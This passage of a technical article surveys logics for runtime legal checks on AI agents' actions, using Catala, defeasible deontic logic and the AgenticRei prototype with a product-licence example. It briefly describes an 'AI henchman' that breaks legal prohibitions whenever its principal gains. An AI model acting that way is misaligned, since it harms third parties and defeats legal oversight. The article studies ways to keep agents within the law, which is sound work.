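# Defeasible and deontic logic for checking AI agents' actions against the law at runtime

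## What a legal check on an agent's action must decide

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that uses software tools to take actions such as sending messages, publishing files, moving money and installing other programs. The law regulates many of these actions. A runtime legal check is software that checks each action an agent proposes against a set of written legal rules and returns a verdict before the action happens. The rules must be in a form that a computer can apply, and most of the candidate forms come from two branches of logic. Deontic logic studies reasoning about what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Defeasible logics deal with rules whose conclusions hold only if no stronger rule opposes them, which is how most legal rules work.

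Legal scholars have made the fullest case that AI agents should themselves obey the law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that agents in high-stakes positions, above all in government, should refuse illegal actions even when their principals (the people they work for) order them. They think liability after the fact is not enough, because lawless behaviour by an agent may be hard to detect, a company may lack the assets to pay damages, and immunities shield governments and their officials from suit. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that by default an agent lacks the fear of prison or disgrace that restrains a human official. So the law has to take effect before the act. A law-following agent must judge the risk of illegality for each action it considers, since asking a human lawyer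 every time would make it too slow to be useful.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI systems to make this judgement by reading the law in its natural-language form, rather than by following the hard-coded legal commands that earlier writers imagined. This is sensible because statutes are long, they change, and they are full of words like "reasonable" that no programmer can define once and for all. With a rule engine outside the model, however, the same facts and rules always yield the same verdict, and an auditor can see which rule produced it. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how anyone could tell an agent's good-faith reading of the law from a mere rationalisation. An external engine partly addresses this concern, because a model that has reached a convenient reading cannot impose it on the engine, but someone must first translate the law into rules.

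### From proposed action to verdict

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, a prototype whose three steps show how such a check works.

1. Extract. Software between the agent and its tools intercepts a proposed tool call, or a message to another agent, and reduces it to a triple: who is acting, what the action is, and what it acts on. The software works from the structured call and ignores the model's free text. It also discards any credential whose issuer the policy does not trust.
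2. Evaluate. A rule engine finds the norms that bear on the triple and returns one of three verdicts: permit, prohibit, or default-deny, which covers actions that no rule permits. A permission can carry a duty with it. An agent may install software on a company machine, for instance, but must then notify the head of information security. Timeouts and internal errors also end in default-deny.
3. Apply. The software either lets the call through, with the text of any duty appended to the result, or blocks it and returns a message describing the violation.

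The language model has no part in the decision. Joshi and colleagues cite a joint advisory from the American agencies CISA and NSA and their allied counterparts, which likewise recommends evaluating policy at every tool call instead of once at startup. A legal check also needs a verdict that refers the action to a human, because some questions of law are too uncertain for a machine to settle alone.

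A legal check that blocks every violating action treats norms as hard constraints, but an agent can also weigh norms against its goals. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) assigns a penalty to each violation. In its example, an agent planning relief work after an earthquake picks the plan with the highest total score. Building a shelter within three time units of a shock violates a prohibition and subtracts 5 points, while organising a survivors' camp adds 18. The agent will therefore break a norm whenever doing so raises its total. That may be sensible in disaster relief, but an agent subject to the criminal law that reasoned this way would be close to what O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", which takes a purely instrumental view of legal prohibitions and breaks them when its principal stands to gain.

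### Kinds of norm

A norm is a legal rule that makes something obligatory, forbidden or permitted under stated conditions. An obligation requires an action, such as stopping at a red light. A prohibition forbids one, such as smoking in a restaurant. A permission allows one, such as fishing in a lake if you hold a fishing permit. Deontic logic writes these as O, F and P, although F can be defined using O, since forbidding an action is the same as requiring its omission (F *a* is the same as O not-*a*). For a computer, a norm is written as an if-then rule, with the conditions in the "if" part and the obligation, prohibition or permission in the "then" part. Shams and colleagues also attach a deadline and a penalty. They leave out permissions because agents in their model may do anything that no norm prohibits.

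Norms of this sort are regulative rules, which impose or grant something. Constitutive rules define what counts as what in law, for example that a person who has turned eighteen counts as an adult. They forbid nothing by themselves, but regulative rules can't be applied without them. A ban on selling alcohol to minors has no effect until another rule defines who is a minor.

### A licence to evaluate a product

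Researchers on legal reasoning by computer have a favourite small contract, which Guido Governatori used in his work on contracts and which several others have taken over. A licensor owns a product and lets a licensee test it. Batsakis, Baryannis and colleagues (2018), in *Legal Representation and Reasoning in Practice*, set it out in five articles, which in substance are these:

- Article 1. The licensee receives from the licensor a licence for evaluating the product.
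- Article 2. Without the licensor's prior approval, the licensee must not make the results public. A licensee who publishes without approval has 24 hours to take the material down.
- Article 3. The licensee must not publish comments on the evaluation either, except where the licensee may publish the results.
- Article 4. A licensee with a commission to evaluate the product independently must publish the results.
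- Article 5. A breach of the agreement by the licensee ends the licence automatically.

*Compliance checking on first-order knowledge* (2022) has a simplified version, which keeps the first four articles and drops the 24-hour limit.

Suppose now that the licensee hands the work to an AI agent that can run the product, post to the licensee's website and write on social media. Robaldo and co-authors (2023) break the simplified licence down into eight norms. For the agent they come to this:

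1. The agent must not evaluate the product.
2. If the licensee holds a licence, the agent may evaluate the product.
3. The agent must not publish the results.
4. If the licensor has approved, the agent may publish the results.
5. If the agent has published the results without approval, it must remove them.
6. The agent must not publish comments on the evaluation.
7. If the agent may publish the results, it may publish comments.
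8. If the licensee has a commission for an independent evaluation, the agent must publish the results.

A legal check needs the relations between the eight norms as well as the norms themselves. Each permission overrides the prohibition on the same action, and a commissioned evaluator's duty to publish overrides the prohibition on publishing. If a licensee publishes without approval, removing the publication repairs the violation and makes the licensee compliant again, but the violation still occurred.

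Two of these points are not in the wording of the licence, so encoding even a contract of a few sentences meant adding rules to it. The first is the general ban on evaluating. Article 1 only grants permission to evaluate, which makes sense only if evaluating is otherwise banned. The second gap is more serious, because no article settles whether a commissioned evaluator without approval should publish. Robaldo and co-authors decided that the duty to publish wins, and they acknowledge that this rule is their own addition.

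### The licence as a list of allow and deny lines

The simplest rulebook for a machine is a flat list in which each line allows or denies an action, perhaps on a condition. A first attempt at the licence might be:

```
deny   evaluate
allow  evaluate   if the licensee holds a licence
deny   publish
allow  publish    if the licensor has approved
deny   comment
allow  comment    if the results are published
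```

Suppose the licensee holds a licence and the agent proposes to evaluate the product. Two lines match, one denying the evaluation and the other allowing it. If a denial always wins, the software refuses what the licence allows. If the first matching line wins, the result depends on the order of the lines, and the author must put each exception above its general rule. The author could also fold the exception into the general line: deny evaluation unless the licensee holds a licence. But Article 5 ends the licence on breach, so the line then needs an exception to its exception. Batsakis and colleagues observe that writing exceptions into rules as negative conditions suits stable, self-contained legislation, but requires some rewriting whenever an unforeseen exception arises.

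The line on comments also fails. Suppose the agent has published the results without approval and now proposes a social media post about them. The list allows the post because the results are public, but Article 3 forbids it because the licensee had no permission to publish them. The author might change the condition to "if the licensor has approved". That gives the right answer here but the wrong one for a commissioned evaluator, who must publish, and so may publish and may comment, even without approval. The condition in Article 3 is itself a permission, and a line that tests only facts cannot be used to check whether a permission holds. The author can copy every ground for publishing into the line on comments, but must then update the copy whenever those grounds change.

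Article 4 requires a commissioned evaluator to publish, even without approval. The list forbids publishing without approval, so a licensee who follows it breaches the article. Adding a line that allows publication on commission would remove this conflict, but it would only permit what the article requires. An agent that never proposes to publish would never trigger the check, so it would never be reminded of its duty.

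A flat list does worst when the agent has published material without approval and proposes to take it down, because no line on the list mentions removal. Software that refuses every action the list does not allow, as cautious designs do, will block the one action that could repair the breach. Software that lets unlisted actions through will permit the removal but not require it. The duty to remove the material arises from the earlier violation, and a flat list keeps no record of violations.

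A flat list also doesn't track time. On Batsakis and colleagues' reading, the licence survives the unapproved publication if the material comes down within 24 hours. Ten hours after publication, the licensee can still remove it and keep the licence. At thirty hours, with the material still online, the licence has ended and the agent must stop evaluating. The proposed action matches the same lines of the list at both times, so the list gives the same result. Batsakis and colleagues' own rules are much richer than a flat list, but they don't track time either, so someone outside the system has to supply the fact that a terminating violation has occurred.

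A competent programmer can handle all of this in ordinary code, but has to do the legal reasoning in advance. The code must switch off the matching prohibition whenever a permission comes into force, and switch on the matching permission whenever an obligation does, with the instructions in the right order. A diagram of the contract's possible states helps, but the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the contract. In a logic-based encoding, the engine does this reasoning, and the written norms stay close enough to the articles for a lawyer to compare the two.

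### Requirements for the logic

Most of the requirements follow from these failures. Two come from the setting, because an agent on the internet acts under more than one legal system and the check delays every action it examines.

1. Exceptions: a general rule must apply until an exception does, and adding an exception must not mean rewriting the rule.
2. Priorities: where two applicable norms disagree, the encoding must state openly which one prevails.
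3. Violation duties: the engine must derive the obligations that a breach brings into force, and recognise when fulfilling them repairs the breach.
4. Permissions: rules must be able to grant a permission and to test for one. The encoding also needs a closure rule, which settles cases that no norm covers, such as an agent that wants to send the results to a single colleague.
5. Clashes: some conflicts have no winner. Robaldo and Pozzato (2024), in *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web*, call a conflict irresolvable when none of the conflicting norms is stronger than the others. The commissioned evaluator without approval is in this position if nobody adds a priority by hand, and the engine should then report the clash.
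6. Jurisdictions: the licensor, the licensee and the website's readers may be in three countries with different laws on publishing test results, so the engine must work out whose norms apply.
7. Time: norms have deadlines, some duties last for a period, and licences end.
8. Speed: the verdict has to arrive while the agent waits. In preliminary measurements AgenticRei needed less than ten milliseconds per decision, and a logic that takes minutes is of no use here, however faithful it is to the law.

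All of this assumes that the engine is given correct facts. An engine given the fact "the licensor has approved" will validly conclude that publication is permitted, whether the approval is genuine, forged or inferred from a misread email. AgenticRei's prototype, for example, only simulates the verification of credentials, by matching the names of trusted issuers without checking any signature. The facts also include the description of the action. Whether a post consisting of a link and a thumbs-up counts as a comment on the evaluation is a constitutive question that the licence leaves open, and someone has to answer it before the engine can start. Prakken and Sartor (2015), reviewing the uses of logic in law, distinguish work that deduces legal conclusions from rules already written down from work in which the rules themselves are argued over and interpreted. A runtime check is deductive.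 When a fact or an interpretation is in real doubt, the safe verdict is to refer the action to a human.

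## Rules with exceptions: default logic and Catala

Legislators usually state a general rule first and qualify it afterwards. Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, on people who sell their home at a profit, is typical. Paragraph (a) exempts the profit from income tax if the seller owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. Paragraph (b)(1) caps the exemption at $250,000. Paragraph (b)(2)(A) changes the cap for certain married couples "by substituting '$500,000' for '$250,000'". Paragraph (b)(3) withdraws the exemption from anyone who already used it for another sale in the preceding two years. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) observe in *Catala* that programmers work in the opposite order, putting the most specific cases first and ending with a line that catches everything else.

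Ordinary logic doesn't work for a text like this because it is monotonic, meaning that a new fact never removes a conclusion. The product licence's ban on publishing could be written as a plain if-then statement: if someone is the licensee, that person may not publish the results. Ann is the licensee, so she may not publish. Then the licensor approves, and a second statement implies that she may publish. The first conclusion still stands, so the two conclusions contradict each other, and ordinary logic lets you derive any statement from a contradiction.

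Writing the exception into the rule as a negative condition ("and the licensor has not approved") removes the contradiction. But the rule must then be rewritten for each new exception, and it applies only with proof that the licensor has not approved. If nobody has recorded anything about approval, ordinary logic cannot conclude that the ban applies, whereas lawyers treat the ban as binding until somebody shows that an exception applies.

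### Default rules

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter put this way of reasoning into formal shape in 1980. A default rule in Reiter's logic has the form *a* : *b* / *c*, where *a* is a precondition, *b* a consistency condition and *c* a conclusion. If *a* holds and *b* is consistent with everything else one accepts, conclude *c*. The ban on publishing becomes:

```
licensee : may not publish / may not publish
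```

Until the licensor approves, nothing contradicts the supposition that Ann may not publish, so the ban holds. After approval, the statement that anyone with approval may publish contradicts the supposition, so the default no longer applies, and nobody has to edit it.

Two defaults can also block each other. Lawsky (2017), in *A Logic for Statutes*, has an example about Henry, who is five years old and lives in the United States. People who live in the United States can generally read, and children under six generally can't:

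```
lives in the US : can read    / can read
under six       : cannot read / cannot read
```

If we apply the first default, we conclude that Henry can read, which violates the second default's consistency condition. If we start with the second, it blocks the first. Reiter's logic allows both outcomes. Each is an extension, meaning a set of conclusions that contains the facts and whatever follows from them, applies every default that the set does not contradict, and includes nothing without support. If a checker accepts only what both extensions contain, it has no answer about Henry. If it picks one extension, its verdict depends on an arbitrary choice.

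Lawsky therefore uses a version with priorities, which consists of the facts, the default rules, and a ranking of the rules by strength. Suppose the rule about young children ranks higher. We first accept the facts and everything that follows from them. Then we take the strongest rule and check whether adding it would produce a contradiction. It wouldn't, so we add it and conclude that Henry can't read. The rule about residents of the United States comes next. Adding it would let us derive both that Henry can read and that he can't, so we leave it out. No rules remain, so the only answer is that Henry can't read.

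Lawsky argues that statutes already have this structure. According to a review in the online journal Jotwell, the argument is that the tax code consists of if-then rules and priority rules that determine which of them prevails. Lawsky's main example is the deduction for home mortgage interest, an exception to the general rule that personal interest is not deductible. A reader has to know that the exception takes priority. Default logic requires the encoder to state that priority explicitly, while an encoding in ordinary logic leaves it implicit in the conditions of a rewritten rule. The argument covers only the reasoning done after someone has decided what the words of the statute mean.

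### Catala's default term

Catala is a programming language based on a simplified form of prioritised default logic. Merigoux and colleagues designed it with lawyers, including Lawsky, for taxes, benefits, pensions and other areas where the law describes a calculation and leaves little to judgement. The programmer copies a paragraph of the statute into the file and writes the corresponding code directly underneath, so a lawyer can compare the two.

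The central construct is the default term:

```
⟨ exception 1, ..., exception n | condition :- consequence ⟩
```

The program evaluates it as follows.

1. It evaluates every exception. Exceptions are usually default terms themselves, and each gives either a value or the empty result ∅, which means that the exception does not apply.
2. If two or more exceptions give a value, the whole program stops with a conflict error.
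3. If exactly one exception gives a value, that value is the result, and the program skips the condition.
4. If no exception gives a value, the program tests the condition. If the condition is true, the result is the consequence. If it is false, the result is ∅.

An empty result inside a larger default term does not stop the program, but the program does stop if all the definitions of a variable come out empty, because it then has no value to use.

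Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, illustrate the construct with an income tax of 20%, reduced to 10% for incomes up to $10,000 and to 15% for households with three or more children:

```
⟨ ⟨income ≤ $10,000 :- 10%⟩, ⟨children ≥ 3 :- 15%⟩ | true :- 20% ⟩
```

A childless household with $50,000 pays 20%, because both exceptions are empty and the base condition is always true. With the same income and three children, it pays 15%. A household with $8,000 and three children triggers both exceptions, so the program stops.

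In Catala, the condition serves as the precondition of Reiter's rule, and the list of exceptions replaces the consistency condition. Reiter's rule requires a check against everything one accepts, which in general takes a lot of computation. Catala only evaluates the exceptions that the programmer wrote down, so each run ends in one value or one error and never requires a choice between extensions.

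To settle the clash between the two tax breaks, the programmer makes one an exception to the other:

```
⟨ ⟨ ⟨income ≤ $10,000 :- 10%⟩ | children ≥ 3 :- 15% ⟩ | true :- 20% ⟩
```

The poor household with three children now pays 10%, since the innermost exception gives a value, which passes outwards. A poor household without children also pays 10%, although the low-income rule is nested inside a rule about large families. This is because an exception in Catala does not inherit the condition of the rule it modifies. The Catala tutorial warns about this in its chapter *Conditional definitions and exceptions*. Its invented tax code has a 30% rate for incomes above $100,000 and an exception that lowers the rate to 25% in overseas territories. If the programmer forgets to repeat the income limit in the exception's condition, somebody overseas with an income of $50,000 also pays 25%, and no error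 appears.

In a Catala program, the programmer labels definitions and marks each exception with the label of the definition it overrides. The compiler, which translates Catala into an ordinary programming language, arranges all of a variable's definitions in a tree, with the general rule at the root and exceptions to exceptions further out. The tree is fixed before the program runs. Merigoux and colleagues started with a more general design that compared priorities at run time. They dropped it because they could hardly explain it, it made their proofs much harder, and none of the French and American statutes they examined needed it.

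The compiler also works out the order in which to compute the variables, and rejects any program in which a variable depends on itself. Merigoux and colleagues report that they never encountered a circular reference in the law, but the product licence comes close to having one. The agent may evaluate the product if the licence is in force, the licence is in force if there has been no breach, and evaluating without permission is a breach. A direct translation of these rules makes the permission depend on itself. The programmer can avoid this by distinguishing the licence's status before the act from its status afterwards, but the text of the contract does not make that distinction.

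### Section 121 with numbers

The cap in section 121 takes two definitions in Catala. Slightly simplified, they are:

```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap
  under condition couple_meets_paragraph_A
  consequence equals $500,000
```

A couple meets paragraph (A) if they file a joint return, at least one spouse owned the home long enough, both lived in it long enough, and neither has used the exemption in the past two years. Suppose the gain is $400,000.

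| Sellers | Cap | Tax-free gain | Taxable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single seller who qualifies | $250,000 | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Couple who meet paragraph (A) | $500,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Couple of whom only one lived there long enough | $250,000 | $250,000 | $150,000 |

The third row comes from paragraph (b)(2)(B). For couples who don't meet the requirements of paragraph (A), the limit is the sum of what each spouse's limit would be if they had never married. One spouse would have $250,000 and the other nothing. The Catala program runs the rules for a single person once for each spouse and adds the results.

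If the word "exception" is deleted, the compiler still accepts the program. The single seller still gets $250,000, because the condition of the second definition is false, so a developer who tests only on single sellers will never see the mistake. For the qualifying couple, both definitions of the cap apply and neither has priority over the other, so the program stops with an error.

### An error in place of a verdict

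Merigoux and colleagues say that a conflict of this kind indicates either a mistake by the programmer or a flaw in the law. The missing word is a programmer's mistake. Lawsky (2026), in *Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages*, analyses a flaw in section 121 itself. Subsection (c) gives people who must sell early for certain reasons a proportion of the normal limit. For a couple under paragraph (b)(2)(B), the text does not settle whether to reduce each spouse's own limit and add the results, or to reduce the joint $500,000. Marks (2026), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, explains that the usual tie-breakers fail because neither provision is more specific and, since Congress enacted the whole section at once, neither is later. The Treasury and the tax authority have chosen the separate calculation, and a programmer can follow them. Lawsky argues that where no official has chosen, the code should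 flag the inconsistency and leave the choice to Congress, the courts or the agencies.

Heydari and Leowald (2026) go further in *Closing the Loop* and give both of Catala's errors a legal meaning. They treat a conflict as a sign that the statute is ambiguous and needs judgement, and an empty result as a sign that the statute has a gap. This assumes too much of a program in daily use, because a forgotten "exception" produces the same kind of message as a real ambiguity, and someone has to read the statute to tell them apart.

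An agent should therefore treat a conflict error as a referral to a human. Catala has no such verdict and just stops, so the software that calls it must catch the error and pass it on, along with the message showing the conflicting definitions and the articles they come from. AgenticRei, the prototype described earlier, instead turns internal errors into refusals, which can block a required action such as taking down unapproved results. If the program stopped because it lacked a fact, a lawyer can't help, and the software should look for the fact and run the check again.

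Developers can find many conflicts before an agent encounters them. CUTECat, a tool by Goutagny and colleagues, runs a Catala program on one set of facts and records which conditions decided the outcome. It then reverses one of those conditions, uses a solver to compute facts that fit, and runs the program again. It repeats this until it has explored every path or runs out of time. On the Catala version of the French housing benefits, which is 19,655 lines long including the text of the law, it generated 186,390 test cases in under seven hours of computing time. Each case describes a specific household that a lawyer can check against the statute.

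### What is proved about the compiler

Merigoux and colleagues used F*, a program for writing and checking proofs, to prove that one step of the compiler is correct. This step translates default terms into a small conventional language. An empty result becomes a signal that the surrounding default term catches, and a conflict becomes a signal that nothing catches. The proof shows that the translation preserves types, so a term that yields an amount of money still does afterwards. It also shows that if a default term evaluates to some value, its translation evaluates to the same value. The researchers first tried to show that the translated program follows the original step by step, but it does not, because it delays evaluating each exception until the result is needed. They instead proved that if the original program is translated before and after any one of its steps, the two translations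 eventually reach a common form.

The proof leaves out some features of the language and the earlier stage that builds the tree of exceptions. The working compiler contains a separate version of about 100 lines instead of the proved code, and the two were compared by reading them side by side.

A proof about the compiler cannot show that the program matches the statute. For that, Merigoux and colleagues rely on lawyers reading the code, an approach they tested on 18 law students without programming experience. They planted a bug in the Catala version of section 121 by reversing a comparison. After a short introduction and a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but only two of the seven had spotted the bug. The researchers find this very encouraging after a two-hour course. For legal checks on agents, however, the result is a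 warning, because five students were ready to certify code that contained an error they had missed.

Careful encoding does reveal errors, however. When Merigoux and colleagues encoded the French family benefits, which rest on 27 articles of the Social Security Code, they found that the official online simulator ignored a special rule for families with one child in overseas territories. Their 2021 paper locates the bug in OpenFisca, the open-source project behind the simulator, although Heydari and Leowald place it in the benefit agency's production software. Encoding is also slow work, as four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers covered about 15% of section 121.

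### Catala in 2025 and 2026

The rules for evaluating default terms have not changed since 2021. Goutagny and colleagues restated them in 2024 with the same outcomes and made explicit that two exceptions conflict even when their values agree. Catala's current tutorial describes the same procedure, which is to collect the definitions that apply, take the one that is an exception to all the others, and stop if there is no such definition.

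Other parts of the language have changed, especially its handling of dates. In 2021 Catala measured every duration in days, so the two years in section 121 became 730 days. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes a new date library that lets the programmer specify how to round. Rounding matters because a month after 31 January could be the last day of February or the first of March, and a deadline may depend on which is chosen. The compiler can now also run an analysis tool to check whether the choice of rounding could affect a result.

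Version 1.0.0-alpha came out around August 2025. Its release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of @catala-lang/french-law*, list new translations into Java and the removal of the "with-exceptions" part of the compiler. The 2021 proof covered a with-exceptions translation, so it probably no longer applies to the way the compiler translates current programs. The documentation of version 1.1.0, in OCaml's *package catala*, mentions a "partial certification" and still describes Catala as a research project with an unstable compiler.

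Public bodies' use of Catala is at an early stage. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) reports two proofs of concept, one with the national family benefits fund and one with the tax administration. The tax administration has also been moving its production system to Mlang, which *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* describes, but Mlang is a different tool from Catala. None of these sources reports that a public body relies on Catala for live decisions.

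### Whether a yes or no is enough

Catala computes amounts, dates and yes/no conditions. The 2021 paper gives it no operators for obligation, permission or prohibition, and no notion of violation or repair. An agent's checker could still use it, with a variable such as "action_permitted" that comes out true or false. For the licence, leaving out the declarations, part of the program might be:

```
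definition may_publish equals false

exception definition may_publish
  under condition licensor_has_approved
  consequence equals true

exception definition may_publish
  under condition evaluation_commissioned
  consequence equals true

definition may_comment equals may_publish
```

This approach suits an agent that needs a decision at the moment of action, because a program can compute that decision from facts. The last line handles the article that the flat list of allow and deny lines could not, because permission to comment now follows permission to publish, whatever the ground for it. If two answers are too few, Catala lets the programmer define a type with more, such as "permit", "refuse", "permit with a duty" and "refer to a human". Catala is also fast enough for runtime checks. Merigoux and colleagues measured half a millisecond for a family benefits calculation after compilation,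 and about 150 milliseconds without compilation. Many of the questions behind a legal verdict are constitutive, such as whether a licence is in force or a household counts as large, and these need no deontic operators.

If the licensor has approved and the licensee also has a commission, both exceptions in the program above apply. The program then stops with a conflict error, even though both exceptions allow the agent to publish. To avoid the error, the programmer has to join the two conditions with "or" or rank one exception above the other, although the licence gives no reason to rank them.

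A more serious problem is that Catala treats variables for duties and permissions as unrelated. If the programmer adds "must_publish" for the commissioned evaluator but forgets the second exception above, the program reports that a commissioned evaluator without approval must publish and also may not publish. Catala raises no error, because it detects conflicts only between definitions of the same variable. In a deontic logic the clash would follow from the meaning of obligation and prohibition, whereas in Catala the programmer has to think of it and write a check.

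Violations raise a similar difficulty. A programmer can easily define "must_remove" as true when the results are online and the agent had no permission to publish them. Once the agent takes them down, the variable becomes false, and nothing in the program shows that a breach happened or that the removal repaired it. The programmer can add variables for both, but each run uses only the facts it receives, so other software must keep the history.

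Catala has a special type for yes/no questions, the "condition", which is false unless some rule makes it true. If the programmer declares "action_permitted" as a condition, the program refuses every action that no rule mentions, whereas declaring "action_forbidden" lets all of those actions through. The choice of variable name thus sets the closure rule, perhaps without anyone noticing. An ordinary definition with no base case is safer because the program then stops when no rule applies.

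Grimmelmann (2022), in *Programming Languages and Law*, helps explain where these difficulties come from. He looks for basic legal concepts that can serve as separate building blocks of programming languages, including exceptions and obligations. Catala adds only exceptions to a standard functional language. Heydari and Leowald propose adding obligations too, with types for obligation, permission and prohibition and a way for one derived obligation to trigger others. They want language models to translate statutes into the extended language, and cite an experiment in which GPT-4.1 turned French tax law into Catala that was syntactically valid 88.8% of the time. Valid syntax means only that the compiler can parse the code, and translating the law faithfully is much harder.

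For an agent whose rules only grant and withhold permission, a yes/no variable in Catala is enough, and Catala's errors are more informative than a silent refusal. Catala could also handle the eight norms of the licence if the programmer carefully encoded every link between duties and permissions, but those links would be built into a logic with deontic operators. The fixed tree of exceptions is harder to maintain when norms come from several authors. Each exception must name the definition it overrides, so anyone adding a norm has to know the existing program and find the norm's place in the tree. The programmer also cannot state a general principle once, such as that a later statute prevails over an earlier one, and must apply it by hand to every pair of definitions that might conflict.

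## Priorities between rules: defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) uses two separate lists, one of norms and one of priorities, instead of Catala's fixed tree of exceptions. An author writes each norm as if it stood alone and adds a short line wherever one norm should prevail over another. Someone still has to find and resolve the conflicts, but they can add an exception without changing the general rule.

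The philosopher Donald Nute developed defeasible logic in the 1980s. Guido Governatori and various co-authors later added to it obligations, permissions and duties that follow a violation.

### Facts, rules and the superiority relation

Facts are statements that nobody disputes in the case at hand, such as that the licensee holds a licence. Governatori and Rotolo (2023), in *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning*, admit only plain facts, so every obligation or permission has to come from a rule. There are three types of rule:

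- A strict rule has no exceptions, for example that every computer scientist is a human.
- A defeasible rule normally holds but can lose to a rule with the opposite conclusion. Most legal norms are of this type.
- A defeater can block a conclusion but can't establish one. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, give the example of customers who must pay within seven days. A defeater for premium customers with special orders removes that deadline and puts nothing in its place.

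The superiority relation is a list of pairs such as *r* > *s*, meaning that rule *r* prevails over rule *s*. A pair matters only when both rules apply and their conclusions conflict.

An obligation to do something conflicts with an obligation not to do it, and with a permission not to do it. Two permissions never conflict, since an agent can be free to publish and free not to. Two rules that grant the same permission don't conflict either. If the licensor has approved publication and the licensee also has a commission, the Catala program described earlier stops with an error, whereas in DDL both rules support the same conclusion.

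### How the engine proves a conclusion

*From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof procedure as a kind of argument, with a case for the conclusion and a reply to every counterargument. To prove a conclusion *p*, the engine goes through four steps.

1. Check the facts and strict rules. If *p* follows from them alone, it is proved. If the opposite of *p* does, *p* fails.
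2. Find an applicable rule for *p*. A rule is applicable if the engine has already proved all its conditions. A defeater is not enough here.
3. List the rules for the opposite of *p*, including defeaters, and discard every rule with a condition that the engine has refuted.
4. For each rule still on the list, find an applicable rule for *p* that is stronger. If even one opposing rule remains unbeaten, *p* fails.

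Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, state the same procedure as a formal condition, which in slightly simplified notation is:

```
+∂ p   if   +Δ p
       or   −Δ not-p, and
            some applicable rule r concludes p, and
            for every rule s that concludes not-p:
                s is discarded, or
                some applicable rule t for p has t > s
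```

Here +Δ means that a conclusion is provable from facts and strict rules alone, and +∂ means that it is provable when defeasible rules can also be used. A minus sign means the engine has shown that no such proof exists.

The rule *t* that beats an opponent can be different from the rule *r* that started the argument. Suppose a licence and a press embargo both forbid the agent from publishing. The licensor's approval overrides the licence's ban, and the editor's release overrides the embargo, but neither permission overrides both bans. Under the procedure above, the two permissions together allow the agent to publish. Governatori and Maher (2017), in *Annotated Defeasible Logic*, call this team defeat. They also describe variants in which a single rule must beat every opponent, and under those variants the engine could not prove that the agent may publish.

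The engine can't refute a statement merely by failing to find a proof of it, so some questions stay undecided. If the only rule on publishing forbids it on condition that publishing is forbidden, the engine can neither prove nor refute the ban. The circular translation of the licence's fifth article, described earlier, has a similar effect once the agent has evaluated the product. Software that calls the engine needs to handle such cases, preferably by referring them to a human.

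Governatori and colleagues prove that the engine never derives both an obligation and a prohibition of the same act, as long as the facts are consistent and the priorities contain no loop. If the engine proves an obligation, it also refutes any permission to do the opposite. Because this link between obligation and permission is part of the proof procedure, DDL rules out the contradictory answers about the commissioned evaluator that Catala gave when an exception was forgotten.

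### The licence's first article

Article 1 of the evaluation licence becomes two rules and a priority:

```
ban:      ⇒ O not-evaluate
licence:  holds-licence ⇒ P evaluate

licence > ban
```

The first rule has no conditions, so it always applies. Section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 has the same structure. It forbids anyone without a credit licence from engaging in credit activities, and Governatori and colleagues encode it in the same way, apart from the penalties.

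| Rules and facts | Ban on evaluating | Permission to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules and the priority, no licence | proved | refuted |
| Both rules and the priority, licence | refuted | proved |
| Both rules without the priority, licence | refuted | refuted |
| No rules about evaluating, licence | refuted | refuted |

In the first row, no fact or rule establishes that there is a licence, so the engine discards the permission without needing proof that a licence is missing. The ban then holds because no remaining rule conflicts with it. In the second row, both rules apply. The engine proves the permission because it is stronger than the ban, the only rule that conflicts with it. The ban fails because no obligation stronger than the permission supports it.

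The third row leaves out the priority, so each rule blocks the other and the engine proves neither conclusion. The verdict then depends on software outside the logic. A checker that refuses whatever the rules don't permit will block an evaluation that the contract allows, while one that allows whatever the rules don't forbid will let it through.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the second kind of test. An agent learns to play a version of Pac-Man in which norms require "benevolence" towards the ghosts. At each step, software translates the state of the game into facts, adds the norms, and runs SPINdle, a theorem prover for DDL. If SPINdle proves that the chosen action is forbidden, the agent receives a punishment. In an earlier design, the same software removed forbidden actions before the agent chose. In both designs, the agent is free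 to act when two norms cancel each other out.

The third and fourth rows of the table are identical, although two norms clash in the third and no norm exists in the fourth. A checker that uses only these results can't show a lawyer which problem has occurred. A weaker notion of proof, called support, separates the two cases. Governatori and Rotolo define a statement as supported if there is an argument for it that no stronger rule overrides, even when an equally strong argument opposes it. Both the ban and the permission are supported in the third row, and neither is in the fourth, so a checker that also tests for support can distinguish a clash from a missing norm.

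### When neither rule is stronger

An unresolved conflict can affect other conclusions further along. Suppose the licensor has granted a licence, but two logs disagree about whether the licensee later broke the agreement, which would have ended it. The rulebook contains the two rules of Article 1 and three more:

```
first-log-shows-breach      ⇒ ended
second-log-shows-no-breach  ⇒ not ended
ended                       ⇒ O not-evaluate
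```

The last rule is stronger than the permission for licence holders. Neither log is more reliable than the other, so the engine can prove neither that the licence has ended nor that it hasn't. The statement that the licence has ended is therefore ambiguous, and the engine can continue in two ways.

- Ambiguity blocking confines the doubt to the disputed statement. The engine has not proved that the licence ended, so it discards the last rule. The permission prevails over the general ban, and the agent may evaluate.
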